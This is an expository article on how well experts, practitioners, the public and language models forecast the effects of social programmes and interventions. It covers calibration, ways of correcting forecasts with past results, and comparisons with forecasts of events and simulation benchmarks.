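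These forecasters could have drawn on an earlier round of results from 2009, when the researchers found large gains in infrastructure and economic activity but no clear change in institutions. The later gain was two-thirds of the earlier one, which implies an earlier gain of about 0.3 SD. A benchmark forecast that the effects would stay at their 2009 levels would therefore have missed by about 0.1 SD on infrastructure and economic activity and by 0.06 SD on institutions. The policymakers expected too much despite their local knowledge.

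### People who have been through a programme

The people a programme serves know their own circumstances better than officials do, but they never see how they would have fared without it. In *Can Business Owners form Accurate Counterfactuals?* (2016), David McKenzie, an economist at the World Bank, tested whether business owners can estimate the outcome they didn't experience. He asked winners of a business plan competition, who received an average of $50,000 each, how their businesses would have fared if they had lost, and asked losers how theirs would have fared if they had won.

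The losers judged fairly well how much winning would have raised their chance of running a business, but the real effect may have been close to the largest possible, which left little room to overestimate it. They greatly overestimated how much winning would have helped their firms grow. The winners overestimated how much the prize had helped them stay in business and grow. The owners' answers also could not show which kinds of owner had gained most.

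People predict some outcomes better than others. In *A Firm of One's Own*, a study of cash grants and business training for unemployed young people, Pamela Jakiela and colleagues found that participants had "remarkably accurate beliefs" about how the programs changed the kind of work people did. Participants may find it easier to judge whether someone would have started a business than how much that business would have sold.

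A German experiment tested whether taking part in a study helps people predict its results. Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, first asked 3,133 adults whether the government should spend more on schools. One group received no information, a second group learned that Germany spent €7,300 a year on each pupil, and a third could click to see that figure. The researchers then asked 127 economics professors and about 6,200 members of the public to predict what share of each group wanted more spending.

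The table compares the professors with members of the public who forecast without help. The last two rows show support in each of the other groups minus support in the group without information.

| | Result | Economists' forecast | Public's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support with no information | 77% | 65% | 47% |
| Support when told the figure | 59% | 49% | 41% |
| Support when offered the figure | 72% | 53% | 40% |
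| Effect of telling people | −18 points | −16 points | −6 points |
| Effect of offering the figure | −5 points | −12 points | −7 points |

The economists forecast all three levels of support more accurately than the public did. They also forecast the effect of telling people the figure fairly accurately, while the public badly underestimated it. Grewenig and colleagues conclude that economists were better at forecasting effects in general, but the public's forecast was more accurate for the effect of offering the figure.

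The economists seem to have understood how the information would change people's minds, but they may have overestimated how many people would click to see it. Their forecasts of 12 and 16 points imply that about three-quarters would click, but only 23% did. If those who clicked reacted like the people who were told the figure, support should have fallen by 23% of 18 points, or about 4 points, which is close to the actual 5.

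About half the public forecasters had taken part in the original experiment before making their predictions, but this barely helped. Like those who had not taken part, they forecast that telling people the figure would lower support by 6 points. Other aids improved forecasts of the level of support but did little to improve forecasts of effects. Telling forecasters that 78% had wanted more spending in 2019 raised their average forecast for the group without information from 47% to 53%. Their forecast of the effect of telling people the figure moved only from −6 to −7 points. Offering €1 for a correct answer also produced a forecast of −7.

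Economists who worked on education made much the same forecasts as the other economists, but only about 8% of the professors, roughly ten people, had published in that field.

### Why experience helps so little

Practitioners usually see what happens to the people they help, but not what would have happened without that help. In the job training lottery, for example, a trainer would see 550 winners find work, though only 50 of those jobs were due to the course.

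McKenzie's study gives the clearest support for the idea that people mispredict effects because they lack a comparison group, since winners of the competition overestimated the prize's effect. The German experiment also fits, because people who had experienced one version of a survey were no better at predicting the difference between versions. But a missing comparison group cannot be the whole explanation, because researchers who run trials see comparison groups regularly, and those who had run more than five nudge trials still overestimated the effects of other nudges.

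Slow feedback could also keep practitioners from learning. Sierra Leonean officials waited four years for GoBifo's first results and eleven for the later ones, long enough for many officials to change jobs. Officials do seem to want such results. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2020) worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities and found that mayors and other local officials would pay to learn evaluation results and changed their beliefs after learning them.

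Getting the results is not enough if people misread them, however. Vivalt and Coville tested this by showing people invented study results after they had made their forecasts. A person who weighs evidence correctly moves from an old estimate to a new one by this rule:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate).

The weight k that a person gives to a study's result lies between 0 and 1. It should be higher when the study is precise or the person was unsure to begin with, and it should not depend on whether the result is good news. In most versions of the analysis, people gave more weight to results above their own estimate than to results below it. There was also some evidence that they took too little account of the studies' precision.

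Vivalt and Coville simulated the effect of these habits on a typical person who reads six studies of cash payments. The person ends up expecting a gain of 4.5 percentage points, but would expect 4.1 if they weighed the studies correctly. Their 95% range is also too narrow, spanning 2.2 points instead of 3.2. Officials and researchers did not differ significantly in these habits, so the habits do not explain why officials were more optimistic at the start. A possible explanation is that the two groups had seen different evidence before the survey.

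Ahrenshop, Golden and colleagues (2023), in *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, asked 280 people, mostly academics, to predict the results of a trial in Pakistan. In the trial, provincial politicians recorded phone messages for their constituents, some of which asked a question that constituents could answer on the keypad. The messages had no significant effect on what constituents thought of the politician or the government, or on their willingness to hold the politician to account. The average forecasts were often more than five times the measured effects.

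The researchers also told the forecasters that a pilot had found no effect, and asked them to revise their forecasts. People who claimed no expertise in the subject lowered theirs, but those who called themselves experts were much more reluctant to do so. The full trial also found no effect, though an expert could reasonably have thought that the team had fixed the design after the pilot.

Slow feedback explains only part of the problem. Training did not improve the cancer specialists' forecasts, although a brief module offers much less feedback than years of prompt results would. Broockman and colleagues also found that differences in the information available to political practitioners did not meaningfully explain which of them predicted well.

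Having a stake in a programme's success may also make forecasters too optimistic, which fits the Sierra Leonean case, where the government ran the programme. The most direct evidence comes from doctors and scientists who lead clinical trials. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* compared their forecasts for their own trials with what happened. They were too optimistic about the main results and about practical matters such as recruiting enough patients and finishing on time.

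McGill University's *How well can you predict the outcome of clinical trials?* (2018) reports that cancer experts' forecasts for more than a dozen trials in their field were not very accurate and, if anything, were too pessimistic. The work was unpublished, but the contrast with the inflated forecasts of people responsible for a trial suggests that this responsibility, rather than a general wish for one's field to succeed, inflates forecasts. Forecasts from a programme's own managers therefore call for more caution than forecasts from people who do similar work elsewhere.

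The political professionals earn their living from persuasion, yet they expected smaller effects than laypeople did, so a stake in success does not explain their results. Their main difficulty was telling strong messages from weak ones, which optimism about every message would not cause. Halving all their forecasts might bring the forecasts closer to the true effects, but it would not help a campaign choose which message to use.

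## Judging stated confidence and correcting a forecast

People's forecasts of effects are usually poorly calibrated. They tend to be too high, with ranges that are too narrow. A forecaster can have either fault without the other, and the two need different remedies, so it helps to check whether the results outside the range fall above or below it.

Suppose a forecaster gives many 80% ranges, each reaching 0.13 SD above and below her central forecast. If her forecasts are right on average and the results scatter around them with a standard deviation of 0.10 SD, 80% of the results will fall inside her ranges. The other rows of this invented example show what happens if she has one or both faults.

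| Fault | Results inside the range | Results below it | Results above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Forecasts 0.10 SD too high | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| Ranges half as wide as they should be | 48% | 26% | 26% |
| Both | 31% | 64% | 5% |

The forecasts are too high if nearly all the misses are outcomes below the range, and the ranges are too narrow if the misses are split evenly above and below. The optimistic forecaster in the second row could get back to 80% coverage by making her ranges about 45% wider. But her central forecasts would still be too high, and a city that compares them with costs would still fund the wrong programmes.

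### Forecasts of long-run effects

In many forecasting studies, people give only one number per treatment, so the results cannot show whether their ranges are too narrow. David Rhys Bernard and Philipp Schoenegger asked for more than one number in their study of long-run effects. They collected 25,980 forecasts from 511 people about the short-run and long-run effects measured in seven randomized trials, each of which followed people for at least five years.

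Researchers normally have to wait years to score such forecasts. Bernard explained on Manifund that he avoided the wait by using trials that had started long before and had long-run results due in 2023. Only results from early follow-ups, typically after two years, were available at the time. If the long-run results came from year 10, a forecaster had to predict eight years of unknown developments, but Bernard could score the forecast almost at once.

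He recruited academics through the Social Science Prediction Platform, laypeople through the survey site Prolific, and experienced forecasters with strong records on the forecasting sites Good Judgment Open, Metaculus and Manifold. The academics and the experienced forecasters both beat the laypeople on every measure. The experienced forecasters also beat the academics on the log score, though not on absolute error. All three groups were overconfident, but the experienced forecasters were the least so.

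Two people with the same central forecast can get different log scores. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability density that a forecaster gave to the actual result, and higher is better. For example, two people might both forecast 0.10 SD, but one gives an 80% range of 0.06 to 0.14 and the other gives 0.00 to 0.20. If their forecasts follow a bell curve, they score as follows.

| Result | Score with the narrow range | Score with the wide range |
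|---|---|---|
| 0.09 SD | 2.50 | 1.62 |
| 0.02 SD | −0.74 | 1.11 |

A forecaster who uses the narrow range gains 0.87 points when the result is close to her forecast and loses 1.84 when it is not, so she has to be right about twice as often as she is wrong to break even. The experienced forecasters' advantage over the academics seems to have come largely from caution about using narrow ranges.

Neither group consistently beat a set of simple benchmark forecasts. Averaging people's forecasts improved accuracy. Bernard and Schoenegger also gave some people, chosen at random, advice on good forecasting, more details of the programme or information about the place where it ran, but found no evidence that any of these improved accuracy.

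The result for experienced forecasters rests on few people and few trials. Bernard planned to pay 30 of them about $100 each, and put his chance of recruiting that many at 75% if he got the money. He got the money but missed the target, and wrote that he had been "significantly overconfident". He spent only $1,100, which would cover 11 people at the planned rate. Each of the 511 participants made about 50 forecasts, but these all concerned the same seven trials, so one surprising trial could affect everyone's score.

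### Forecasters who were told that a pilot had failed

Forecasters would need less outside correction if they lowered their own forecasts after seeing discouraging evidence. Ahrenshop and colleagues tested whether they do, using the trial of politicians' phone messages in Pakistan. They randomly assigned forecasters to learn about the earlier pilot, which had found no effect, either before or after making their forecasts. Learning about the pilot first made almost no difference to the effects people expected, and forecasters who knew its result were still too optimistic.

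The news did change forecasts of response rates. Forecasters who knew that the pilot had failed expected the share of households answering the phone to be 5 percentage points lower, and the share of those who then responded to the politician's question to be 8 points lower. The second drop came almost entirely from people who said they were unfamiliar with this type of research. Their forecasts were 16 points lower, compared with 0.4 points lower among those who called themselves familiar with it. Forecasters who expected fewer responses should also have expected smaller effects, because a message is unlikely to influence someone who never hears it, but they did not.

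Ahrenshop and colleagues doubt that selective publication explains this optimism. They point out that about half of the published randomized trials in economics find no statistically significant effect, so academics see many disappointing results. This weakens the publication explanation but does not rule it out. In the earlier example of a reminder that raised take-up by 1.6 points, only one trial in eight found a significant effect. If half of the trials in a journal reported a significant effect, readers would still overestimate how well the reminder works.

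### Whether confident forecasters are more accurate

DellaVigna and Vivalt found that people on the prediction platform who reported more confidence were less accurate. A city with several conflicting forecasts from the platform would therefore have been wrong to follow the most confident forecaster.

In DellaVigna and Pope's typing study, confidence did predict accuracy for some groups. After making 15 forecasts, each person estimated how many were within 100 points of the actual score. PhD students, MBA students and online workers who gave higher numbers had smaller errors, but they were no better at ranking the treatments. DellaVigna and Pope do not list academics among the groups whose confidence predicted accuracy.

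Vivalt offers a partial explanation. In the platform's data, which follow the same people across many studies, overconfident forecasters drive the negative relationship. DellaVigna (2025) shared a comment describing them as a persistently overconfident subset of forecasters. Such people could reverse the overall pattern even if everyone's confidence is informative, as in this invented example.

| | Stated confidence | Share of forecasts that were right |
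|---|---|---|
| Ann, easier questions | 90% | 60% |
| Ann, harder questions | 80% | 40% |
| Ben, easier questions | 70% | 75% |
| Ben, harder questions | 50% | 55% |

Ann is more confident than Ben and less accurate, but each of them is more accurate on the questions where they feel more confident. A reader would be wrong to prefer Ann's forecasts to Ben's, but could reasonably trust Ann more on her 90% questions than on her 80% ones. Language models also seem to be more accurate where they are more confident. Vivalt found that they gave wider ranges for effects that were harder to predict, and that their 80% ranges contained the actual effect about 80% of the time.

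The typing task may also have favored confident forecasters. The students and online workers often misjudged the overall level of the scores, although they had seen three reference results. Someone who had studied those results carefully would have had good reason to feel confident. They would also have made smaller errors, but would not necessarily have ranked the treatments better. This explanation fits DellaVigna and Pope's findings, but they did not test it.

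The safest policy is to ignore differences in confidence between people unless there is a record of how often each has been right.

### Collecting the forecasts

**Whom to ask.** The best people to ask are those whose earlier forecasts have been scored. Without such records, academics are a reasonable choice, and PhD students are as good as professors. Anyone planning a trial can also use the prediction platform's paid panel. Development Impact, a World Bank blog, describes the panel as just over 60 graduate students, researchers and faculty members who forecast regularly. A recruitment notice from September 2025 offered members $400 a year, plus $300 for high accuracy.

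DellaVigna and colleagues recommend asking 15 to 30 people for forecasts in studies like those in their pilot. Forecasts of the effect of home visits on HIV testing had a standard deviation of 0.18 SD. Dividing this by the square root of the number of forecasters gives the standard error of the average forecast, which is 0.05 SD for 15 people and 0.03 SD for 30.

The pilot had 73 forecasts of that effect, and the 95% range for their average was 0.19 to 0.27 SD. This range shows how precisely the survey measured average opinion, not how uncertain the effect is. It would be the same if home visits did nothing. Presenting it as a range for the effect would therefore be far too confident, and increasingly so as more people answered, because the range would narrow.

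Forecasters should see the average and standard deviation of the outcome in a comparison group. They can then answer in whichever units they know best, since the units made no difference in the pilot.

The range of the slider matters more. In the pilot, answers averaged 0.21 SD with the longer slider and 0.12 SD with the shorter one. People seem to have taken the ends of the slider as a hint about which effects were plausible. The shorter slider did not simply cut off high answers, since only one person chose its maximum.

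The slider even affected comparisons between programmes. One of the pilot's trials, in Burkina Faso, gave some villages cash, others cash and assets, and others cash, assets and help with nutrition. The table shows the average forecast effect on food consumption.

| | Cash | Cash and assets | Cash, assets and nutrition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter slider | 0.15 SD | 0.12 SD | 0.15 SD |
| Longer slider | 0.22 SD | 0.26 SD | 0.28 SD |

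People who used the longer slider appeared to think each addition would help, while those who used the shorter one appeared to think the additions would achieve nothing. At most 37 people used each slider, so these differences are rough. The trials had no results yet, so the pilot could not show which slider gave more accurate forecasts.

Asking people to type a number in a box avoids giving them a hint. Typed forecasts averaged 0.16 SD, between the averages for the two sliders, but varied more. An organisation should keep using the same format, because a correction based on answers from one slider will not suit answers from another.

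**How to ask for a range.** A survey can get an 80% range by asking forecasters for one number they think the result has a 10% chance of falling below and another they think it has a 10% chance of exceeding. The survey should say whether the range is for the true effect or for the result the trial will report.

Forecasters' answers are usually combined by taking the mean, but the median is safer if a few answers are extreme. If five people forecast 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 1.00, the mean is 0.34 and the median is 0.20. Evans and colleagues tried six ways to choose between two policies: the mean, the median, the highest forecast, the lowest forecast, the share of people who preferred each policy, and the mean divided by the spread of opinion. Only some of the six beat a coin toss, so there is little reason to use an elaborate method.

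### Correcting the average

An organisation that has kept its past forecasts and results can use them to correct a new forecast:

corrected effect = a + b × forecast.

The numbers a and b describe the straight line that best fits the past results plotted against the forecasts. If a is 0 and b is 1, the forecast needs no correction. If b is 0, the forecasts contain no useful information, and the formula gives the average past result whatever anyone predicts. Vivalt argues in *Forecasting research results* that beliefs are worth collecting as long as they are at least somewhat informative, which in this formula means that b is above 0.

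Forecasters who are always too optimistic by the same amount make a negative. Noise in the forecasts makes b smaller, even if the forecasters are right on average, because an unusually high forecast is often high partly by mistake. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the true effects,

b = V / (V + N),

where V is the variance of the true effects and N is the variance of the mistakes. Suppose that true effects have a standard deviation of 0.10 SD and one person's mistakes have a standard deviation of 0.20 SD. Then b is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04), or 0.2, so four-fifths of any difference between that person's forecasts should be ignored. Averaging 20 people with independent mistakes reduces N to 0.002 and raises b to 0.83. A correction fitted on individuals would therefore shrink a group's average far too much.

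Across five studies with 640 behavioural scientists, Bowen found that their forecasts were both noisy and too optimistic.

### A worked example

Suppose a city used the same survey to collect forecasts from 20 people for each of eight earlier programmes, and later ran a trial of each programme. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Past programme | Average forecast (SD) | Result (SD) |
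|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.17 |

The forecasts average 0.20 and the results average 0.09. The best-fitting line, which a spreadsheet can calculate, has intercept a = 0.01 and slope b = 0.4.

The city is now considering a scheme that provides childcare for people looking for work. Twenty people forecast an effect of 0.20 SD, and their typical 80% range is 0.14 to 0.26. The scheme costs $1.2 million, and the city values each 0.01 SD of benefit at $100,000, so the scheme pays for itself if its effect is above 0.12 SD. The whole range is above that level, and the central forecast implies a net gain of $800,000, so on these figures the city should fund the scheme.

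The corrected effect is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.09 SD. The benefits would then be worth $900,000 and the city would lose $300,000, so the correction reverses the decision.

The city also has to replace the range, and past misses show how wide the new one should be. The typical distance between the eight results and the fitted line is about 0.07 SD. (To get this, add up the squared distances, divide by six and take the square root. Dividing by six rather than eight allows for having used the same data to choose a and b.) The 80% range for a new result then extends on each side by

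1.44 × 0.07 × √(1 + 1/8 + (f − 0.20)² / 0.085).

Here f is the new forecast, 0.20 is the average past forecast, and 0.085 is the sum of the squared distances between the past forecasts and their average. The multiplier 1.44 is standard for an 80% range with so few cases. For the childcare scheme, the margin is 0.11 SD on each side, so the range is −0.02 to 0.20, nearly twice as wide as the forecasters' own range.

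That range is for the result of another trial. If the earlier trials had standard errors of about 0.045 SD, some of the scatter around the line came from chance. Removing that chance variation gives a range of about 0.01 to 0.17 SD for the true effect. The scheme has roughly a 30% chance of being worth its cost.

With odds like those, the city might want to test the scheme before deciding. The correction also affects how large the trial should be, because smaller effects are harder to detect. For the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the 5% significance level, a trial needs about 2 × (2.8/d)² people in each group. That is 392 people if the effect is 0.20 SD, but 1,936 if it is 0.09 SD. If the city relied on the original forecast, its trial would be too small to reliably detect the smaller effect. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend using corrected forecasts to choose the size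 of a trial.

### Giving more weight to accurate forecasters

The Social Science Prediction Platform also advises researchers to give more weight to people with good records. A common method is to weight each person by one divided by their average squared error. For Ruth and Omar, the invented forecasters who predicted the effects of four job programmes, this would give Omar 93% of the weight, because his average squared error was much smaller.

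But Ruth's errors followed a pattern that the formula can correct. With a = −0.05 and b = 0.48, her forecasts become 0.00, 0.05, 0.09 and 0.14, close to the actual results of 0.00, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.14. Correcting Omar's forecasts barely improves them, because he mainly went wrong by putting the programmes in the wrong order. After correction, Ruth's forecasts should get almost all the weight.

When forecasters have long records, it is therefore better to correct each person's forecasts before weighting them. Four questions are far too few for this. A line can fit four past results closely and still predict the fifth badly, so Ruth's near-perfect fit may be luck. For people with short records, a plain average with one correction for the whole group is safer.

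### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that the new case resembles the past ones, which is often doubtful even within one field. Someone who halved forecasts based on the flu-message study would still have overestimated the gym programmes' effects more than sevenfold.

Shrinking sometimes makes forecasts worse. In the typing study, a difference of 100 points between two treatments' scores corresponded to a difference of only 53 points between their average forecasts, and the correlation was 0.77. This makes b, the squared correlation divided by 0.53, about 1.1. The average forecasts were already too close together, so shrinking them would have increased the error. For three recent language models in Vivalt's data, b is 0.86 to 0.90, so their forecasts need only a little shrinking.

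Even close precedents leave a lot of uncertainty. Across 47 combinations of a development programme and an outcome, such as cash transfers and school enrolment, Vivalt predicted a study's result from the other studies of the same combination. The predictions missed by 0.17 SD on average, although half were within about 0.09 SD.

The risk grows when a new forecast is outside the range of the old ones. Suppose the city's forecasters expect an effect of 0.90 SD from a new law. The formula gives 0.37 SD, with an 80% range of 0.11 to 0.63. But no past forecast was above 0.35, so nothing in the city's data shows that the same line applies at 0.90, or to laws at all.

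The same caution applies to evidence about who forecasts best. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites Bernard's study as one of three reasons to trust superforecasters over specialists on the risk of biological catastrophe. It acknowledges that the evidence is scant and that forecasting development programmes a few years ahead is very different from forecasting catastrophes over a century.

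A short record also leaves b uncertain. In the city's data, the 80% range for b runs from 0.06 to 0.74. This hardly affects the childcare scheme. Its forecast equals the average past forecast, so the formula gives the average past result of 0.09 whatever b is. But for a scheme with a forecast of 0.35, the corrected effect varies from 0.10 to 0.20 across that range, and the city could not tell whether the scheme was worth its cost.

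The past record may be unrepresentative. Only 66 of the platform's first 100 projects had results that DellaVigna and Vivalt could use. If researchers are slower to report disappointing trials, a correction fitted on the available results will leave forecasts too high. Forecasters who know about the correction may also start lowering their own forecasts. The old formula would then correct them twice, so the organisation needs to keep adding new results and refitting the line.

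Someone forecasting the effect of an AI safety law cannot calculate a or b, because she has no list of similar laws with past forecasts and trial results. She can still collect independent forecasts, compare them with a benchmark of no effect and lower them by judgement. If she lowers them, she should publish the original forecasts next to the adjusted ones so readers can see how much she changed them.

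## Forecasts of effects compared with forecasts of events

Researchers have scored far more forecasts of events than of effects, so someone who has to forecast what a law will do may want help from people with a good record of forecasting events. There is little evidence on whether their skill carries over to effects. No one has shown that effects are generally harder to forecast than events either, because the two have been studied separately, with different questions and different scores.

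### Measuring both against a benchmark

Errors in forecasting effects and events are on different scales, so comparing them doesn't show which is harder to forecast. GPT-6 Astra's corrected error in Vivalt's tests was 0.0145, about a fourteenth of the 0.21 that a modestly skilled forecaster of events might score. But most treatment effects are small, so even a forecast of zero for an effect of 0.12 SD has a squared error of only 0.0144. Events are scored as 0 or 1, so forecasts of them can miss by much more.

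A fairer measure compares the forecaster with a benchmark forecast on the same questions:

share of error removed = 1 − (forecaster's error / benchmark's error).

The share of the benchmark's error that a forecaster removes is 100% for a perfect forecaster, 0% for one as accurate as the benchmark, and negative for one who does worse, with no lower limit. When error is measured with Brier scores, this share is called the Brier Skill Score. Davies and Ferris (2022) used it in *Human judgement forecasting tournaments* to score public health trainees in England who forecast events in the COVID-19 pandemic. Seventeen people took part in the first tournament and nine in the second, and most scored above zero in each.

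The result depends on how the study measures error. Halving every miss reduces absolute error by 50% but squared error by 75%. The result depends even more on the benchmark. Suppose 2% of national borders change in a decade. Forecasting 2% for every border gives a Brier score of about 0.02, which is 92% lower than the score from always forecasting 50%. The same forecasts are no improvement on a benchmark that also uses 2%.

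### How two outcomes combine into an effect

The error in an effect forecast is the difference between the errors in the two outcome forecasts, so errors in the same direction at least partly cancel. In the job training lottery, 55% of the winners and 50% of the losers found work. Suppose a forecaster expected a recession that never came, and predicted 49% and 45%. She was 6 points too low for the winners and 5 points too low for the losers, but she forecast an effect of 4 points, only 1 point below the actual effect of 5.

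If the typical errors in the two outcomes are σ₁ and σ₀, and the correlation between them is ρ, the typical error in the effect is

√(σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀).

The table shows the result when each outcome has a typical error of 5 points.

| Correlation between the errors | Typical error in the effect |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 8.7 points |
| 0 | 7.1 points |
| 0.5 | 5.0 points |
| 0.9 | 2.2 points |

When the two outcomes are equally hard to forecast, the effect forecast is more accurate than either outcome forecast if the errors in the two outcome forecasts have a correlation above 0.5. Mistakes about the economy or the kind of people who apply affect both outcome forecasts and largely cancel. Mistakes about how many people attend the course, or how much they learn, affect only one of them and remain in full in the effect forecast.

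Two experiments described earlier show both possibilities. In the German survey on school spending, economists' forecasts of support were 12 points too low for people who received no information and 10 points too low for people who learned the current figure. These errors nearly cancelled, so the forecast of the effect was off by 2 points. In the lost-wallet experiment, the economists' forecast was correct for the fullest wallet but off by 30 points for the empty one, so their forecast of the effect was also off by 30 points.

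The error in a predicted effect also depends on the survey's design. Forecasters may predict each group's outcome separately, as they did for a laboratory trial of AI assistance, or they may see the comparison group's outcome and predict only the treated group's. In the second case, the error in the predicted effect equals the error in the treated group's predicted outcome.

A forecast of an effect can be off by only a few points and still be poor. Suppose employment rates vary across training programmes with a standard deviation of 15 points, while the programmes' effects are typically about 3 points. A forecaster predicts the employment rate with and without each programme, and her typical error for each rate is 5 points, two-thirds smaller than if she always predicted the average rate. If her errors for the two rates have a correlation of 0.9, her typical error for the effect is 2.2 points,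 only a quarter smaller than if she always predicted no effect. If they are independent, her typical error for the effect is more than twice as large as if she always predicted no effect.

In the German experiment, the same people forecast three levels of support and two effects, which allows a direct comparison. For the effects, the economists' average forecasts had 61% less absolute error than predicting no effect, and the public's had 39% less. For the levels, the economists' error was 29% smaller than that from always predicting 50%, but 58% larger than that from predicting the 78% support found in 2019. The economists did better on effects than on levels by either measure, but two effects from one experiment are too few to support a general rule.

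### The record on events

The best-known evidence on forecasting events comes from geopolitics. In 2005 the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts, on subjects such as emerging-market growth and the risk of war. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the experts were overconfident and struggled to beat even simple statistical models. But they took part anonymously and had no prize to win, so the results may understate how well they could have forecast.

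IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, then paid five university groups to compete between 2011 and 2015, as *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* recounts. The questions covered topics such as naval clashes in the South China Sea and the gap between Spanish and German bond yields. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped lead, won with volunteers from around the world. Of its best combined daily forecasts, 86.2% were on the right side of 50%. The combined forecasts beat the simple average of a control group, whose members worked alone without training, by 60%.

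Tetlock and colleagues attribute gains of about 10% each to recruiting better forecasters, training them, and having them work in teams or prediction markets. A further 35% came from better ways of combining forecasts, including a method that moves the average closer to 0% or 100%. The project also put the top 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into teams of their own. Their accuracy did not fall back toward the average the next year, as it would have if they had just been lucky.

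Making the average forecast more extreme improves predictions of events when forecasters hold different information and each is too cautious. In the earlier evidence on effects, most groups' average forecasts were already too large, so an organisation that applied the tournament's method to effect sizes could make its forecasts worse.

Forecasts of social trends have gone less well than forecasts in the geopolitical tournaments. For *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), the Forecasting Collaborative, led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann, invited teams of scientists to forecast 12 monthly measures for the United States. The measures included life satisfaction, support for each main party and bias against Asian Americans. In May 2020, 86 teams received 39 months of past data and forecast the next 12 months. In November, 120 teams used newer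 data to forecast the remaining six months.

The researchers compared the scientists' forecasts with three simple rules: the historical average, a random walk (which starts from the latest value and adds typical past changes) and a straight-line trend. In the first tournament, the scientists were significantly more accurate than all three rules on only one of the 12 measures, and overall they were no more accurate than 802 members of the public. In the second, the scientists beat all three rules on five measures, but their error on political polarization was about twice that of the straight-line trend.

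Across all measures in the second tournament, the three rules' average error was 1.43 times the scientists' error. The scientists' error was therefore 30% lower than this benchmark (1 − 1/1.43), with a 95% range of 21% to 38%. The scientists look better than the rules here, rather than tied with them, because the benchmark averages the three rules. On eight of the 12 measures, at least one rule did about as well as the scientists or better, though nobody could be sure in advance which rule that would be.

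When opinions change slowly, there is little error for a forecast to remove. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* tested forecasts for 60 survey questions in 2021. Its preferred method and one based on past trends both had an average squared error of 29.7, only 9% below the benchmark's 32.7.

The table puts some of these results beside forecasts of effects.

| Forecasts | Benchmark | Type of error | Share removed |
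|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitical events, best combined forecasts | Average of untrained people working alone | Squared | 60% |
| Social trends, second tournament | Average of three simple rules | Absolute | 30% |
| Two effects in the German experiment, economists' average | No effect | Absolute | 61% |
| Nudge-unit trials, individual behavioural scientists | No effect | Squared | −630% |

The nudge forecasts score so badly partly because they are individual forecasts, though even their average could have scored no better than −52%. The geopolitical forecasters had an easier benchmark, since their 60% is relative to other people. None of these rows shows how the same forecasters would have scored on the other kind of question.

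### Simulations that can run history twice

A computer simulation can play out the same situation with and without an intervention. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, June 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations build cities, trade and fight. Computer-controlled players play to turn 60, then a language model reads a report on the game so far and forecasts what happens later. The researchers can also copy the saved game, change one thing in the copy and continue both versions.

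The design covers event forecasts, conditional forecasts (which the June release did not yet include) and forecasts of P(Y | do(X)), where the researchers impose X on the game. A forecast of P(Y | do(X)) is only half of an effect forecast, which also needs the probability of Y in the game without X.

The researchers tested two interventions: switching a civilization's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. They scored each model's forecasts from before and after it learned of the change against the altered game. All nine models in this test forecast more accurately after learning of the change, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

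The models could still forecast the altered games poorly despite these gains. In a separate check, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 with no condition, 0.165 with a condition that changed nothing, and 0.360 with the switch to a republic. Conditional wording therefore made little difference, but the forecasts about the republic were worse than always saying 50%.

Distance into the future also mattered. The scores below are averages for the nine models on yes-or-no questions in unaltered games.

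| Turns after the report | Brier score | Share of error removed, compared with always saying 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.205 | 18% |
| 150 | 0.287 | −15% |
| 210 | 0.264 | −6% |

Forecasts of amounts, such as the number of cities, had 4.8 times as much error at 210 turns as at 30. The models could read the reports almost perfectly, so the difficulty was in forecasting.

Lee and colleagues describe the interventions as demonstrations, not a full test. Freeciv has fixed rules and computer opponents that do not adapt as people would. The evidence on human forecasters is very limited and does not show whether they can forecast the effects of interventions. Ten people made 240 forecasts of cities, technologies and treasuries in two games. Their average forecast had an error of 0.154, slightly worse than the 0.152 from spreading the probability evenly over all the answers.

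A larger version, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. They replayed each situation 1,000 times, which gave them the probability of each outcome instead of a single result that depended on chance. In one test, they gave 24 language models reports on simulated epidemics among 5,000 people and asked how many would become infected after day 20. In separate prompts, they added that a quarter, half or nine-tenths of the population would receive a vaccine on day 21.

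This comes close to a matched comparison of events and interventions. Without vaccination, the benchmark was a forecast that infections would grow as they had in the other simulated epidemics, and only seven of the 24 models had over 75% less error than the benchmark. With vaccination, the average model had 75% less error than the benchmark. But the benchmark for the vaccinated epidemics didn't account for the vaccine, so it was much easier to beat. The models also had less error when more people were vaccinated. At 90% coverage, each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, so the outbreak shrinks whatever else happens.

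Even this test did not score the effect itself. If a model correctly forecasts 400 infections with the vaccine, its estimate of the vaccine's effect may be right, or an error in that estimate may be offset by an error in its forecast of the epidemic. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their scores mix the forecast of the epidemic with the forecast of the response to vaccination. They could separate the two by taking the difference between each model's forecasts for the two versions and comparing it with the difference in the replays.

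The November tests in Freeciv included conditional forecasts, in which a model revises its answer after being given one fact about the next 30 turns. When the fact mattered, the models revised in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But the revisions were the wrong size, and on average they did not improve the forecasts. Academics make a similar error when they rank treatments correctly but misjudge the size of the effects.

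### Superforecasters and what-if questions

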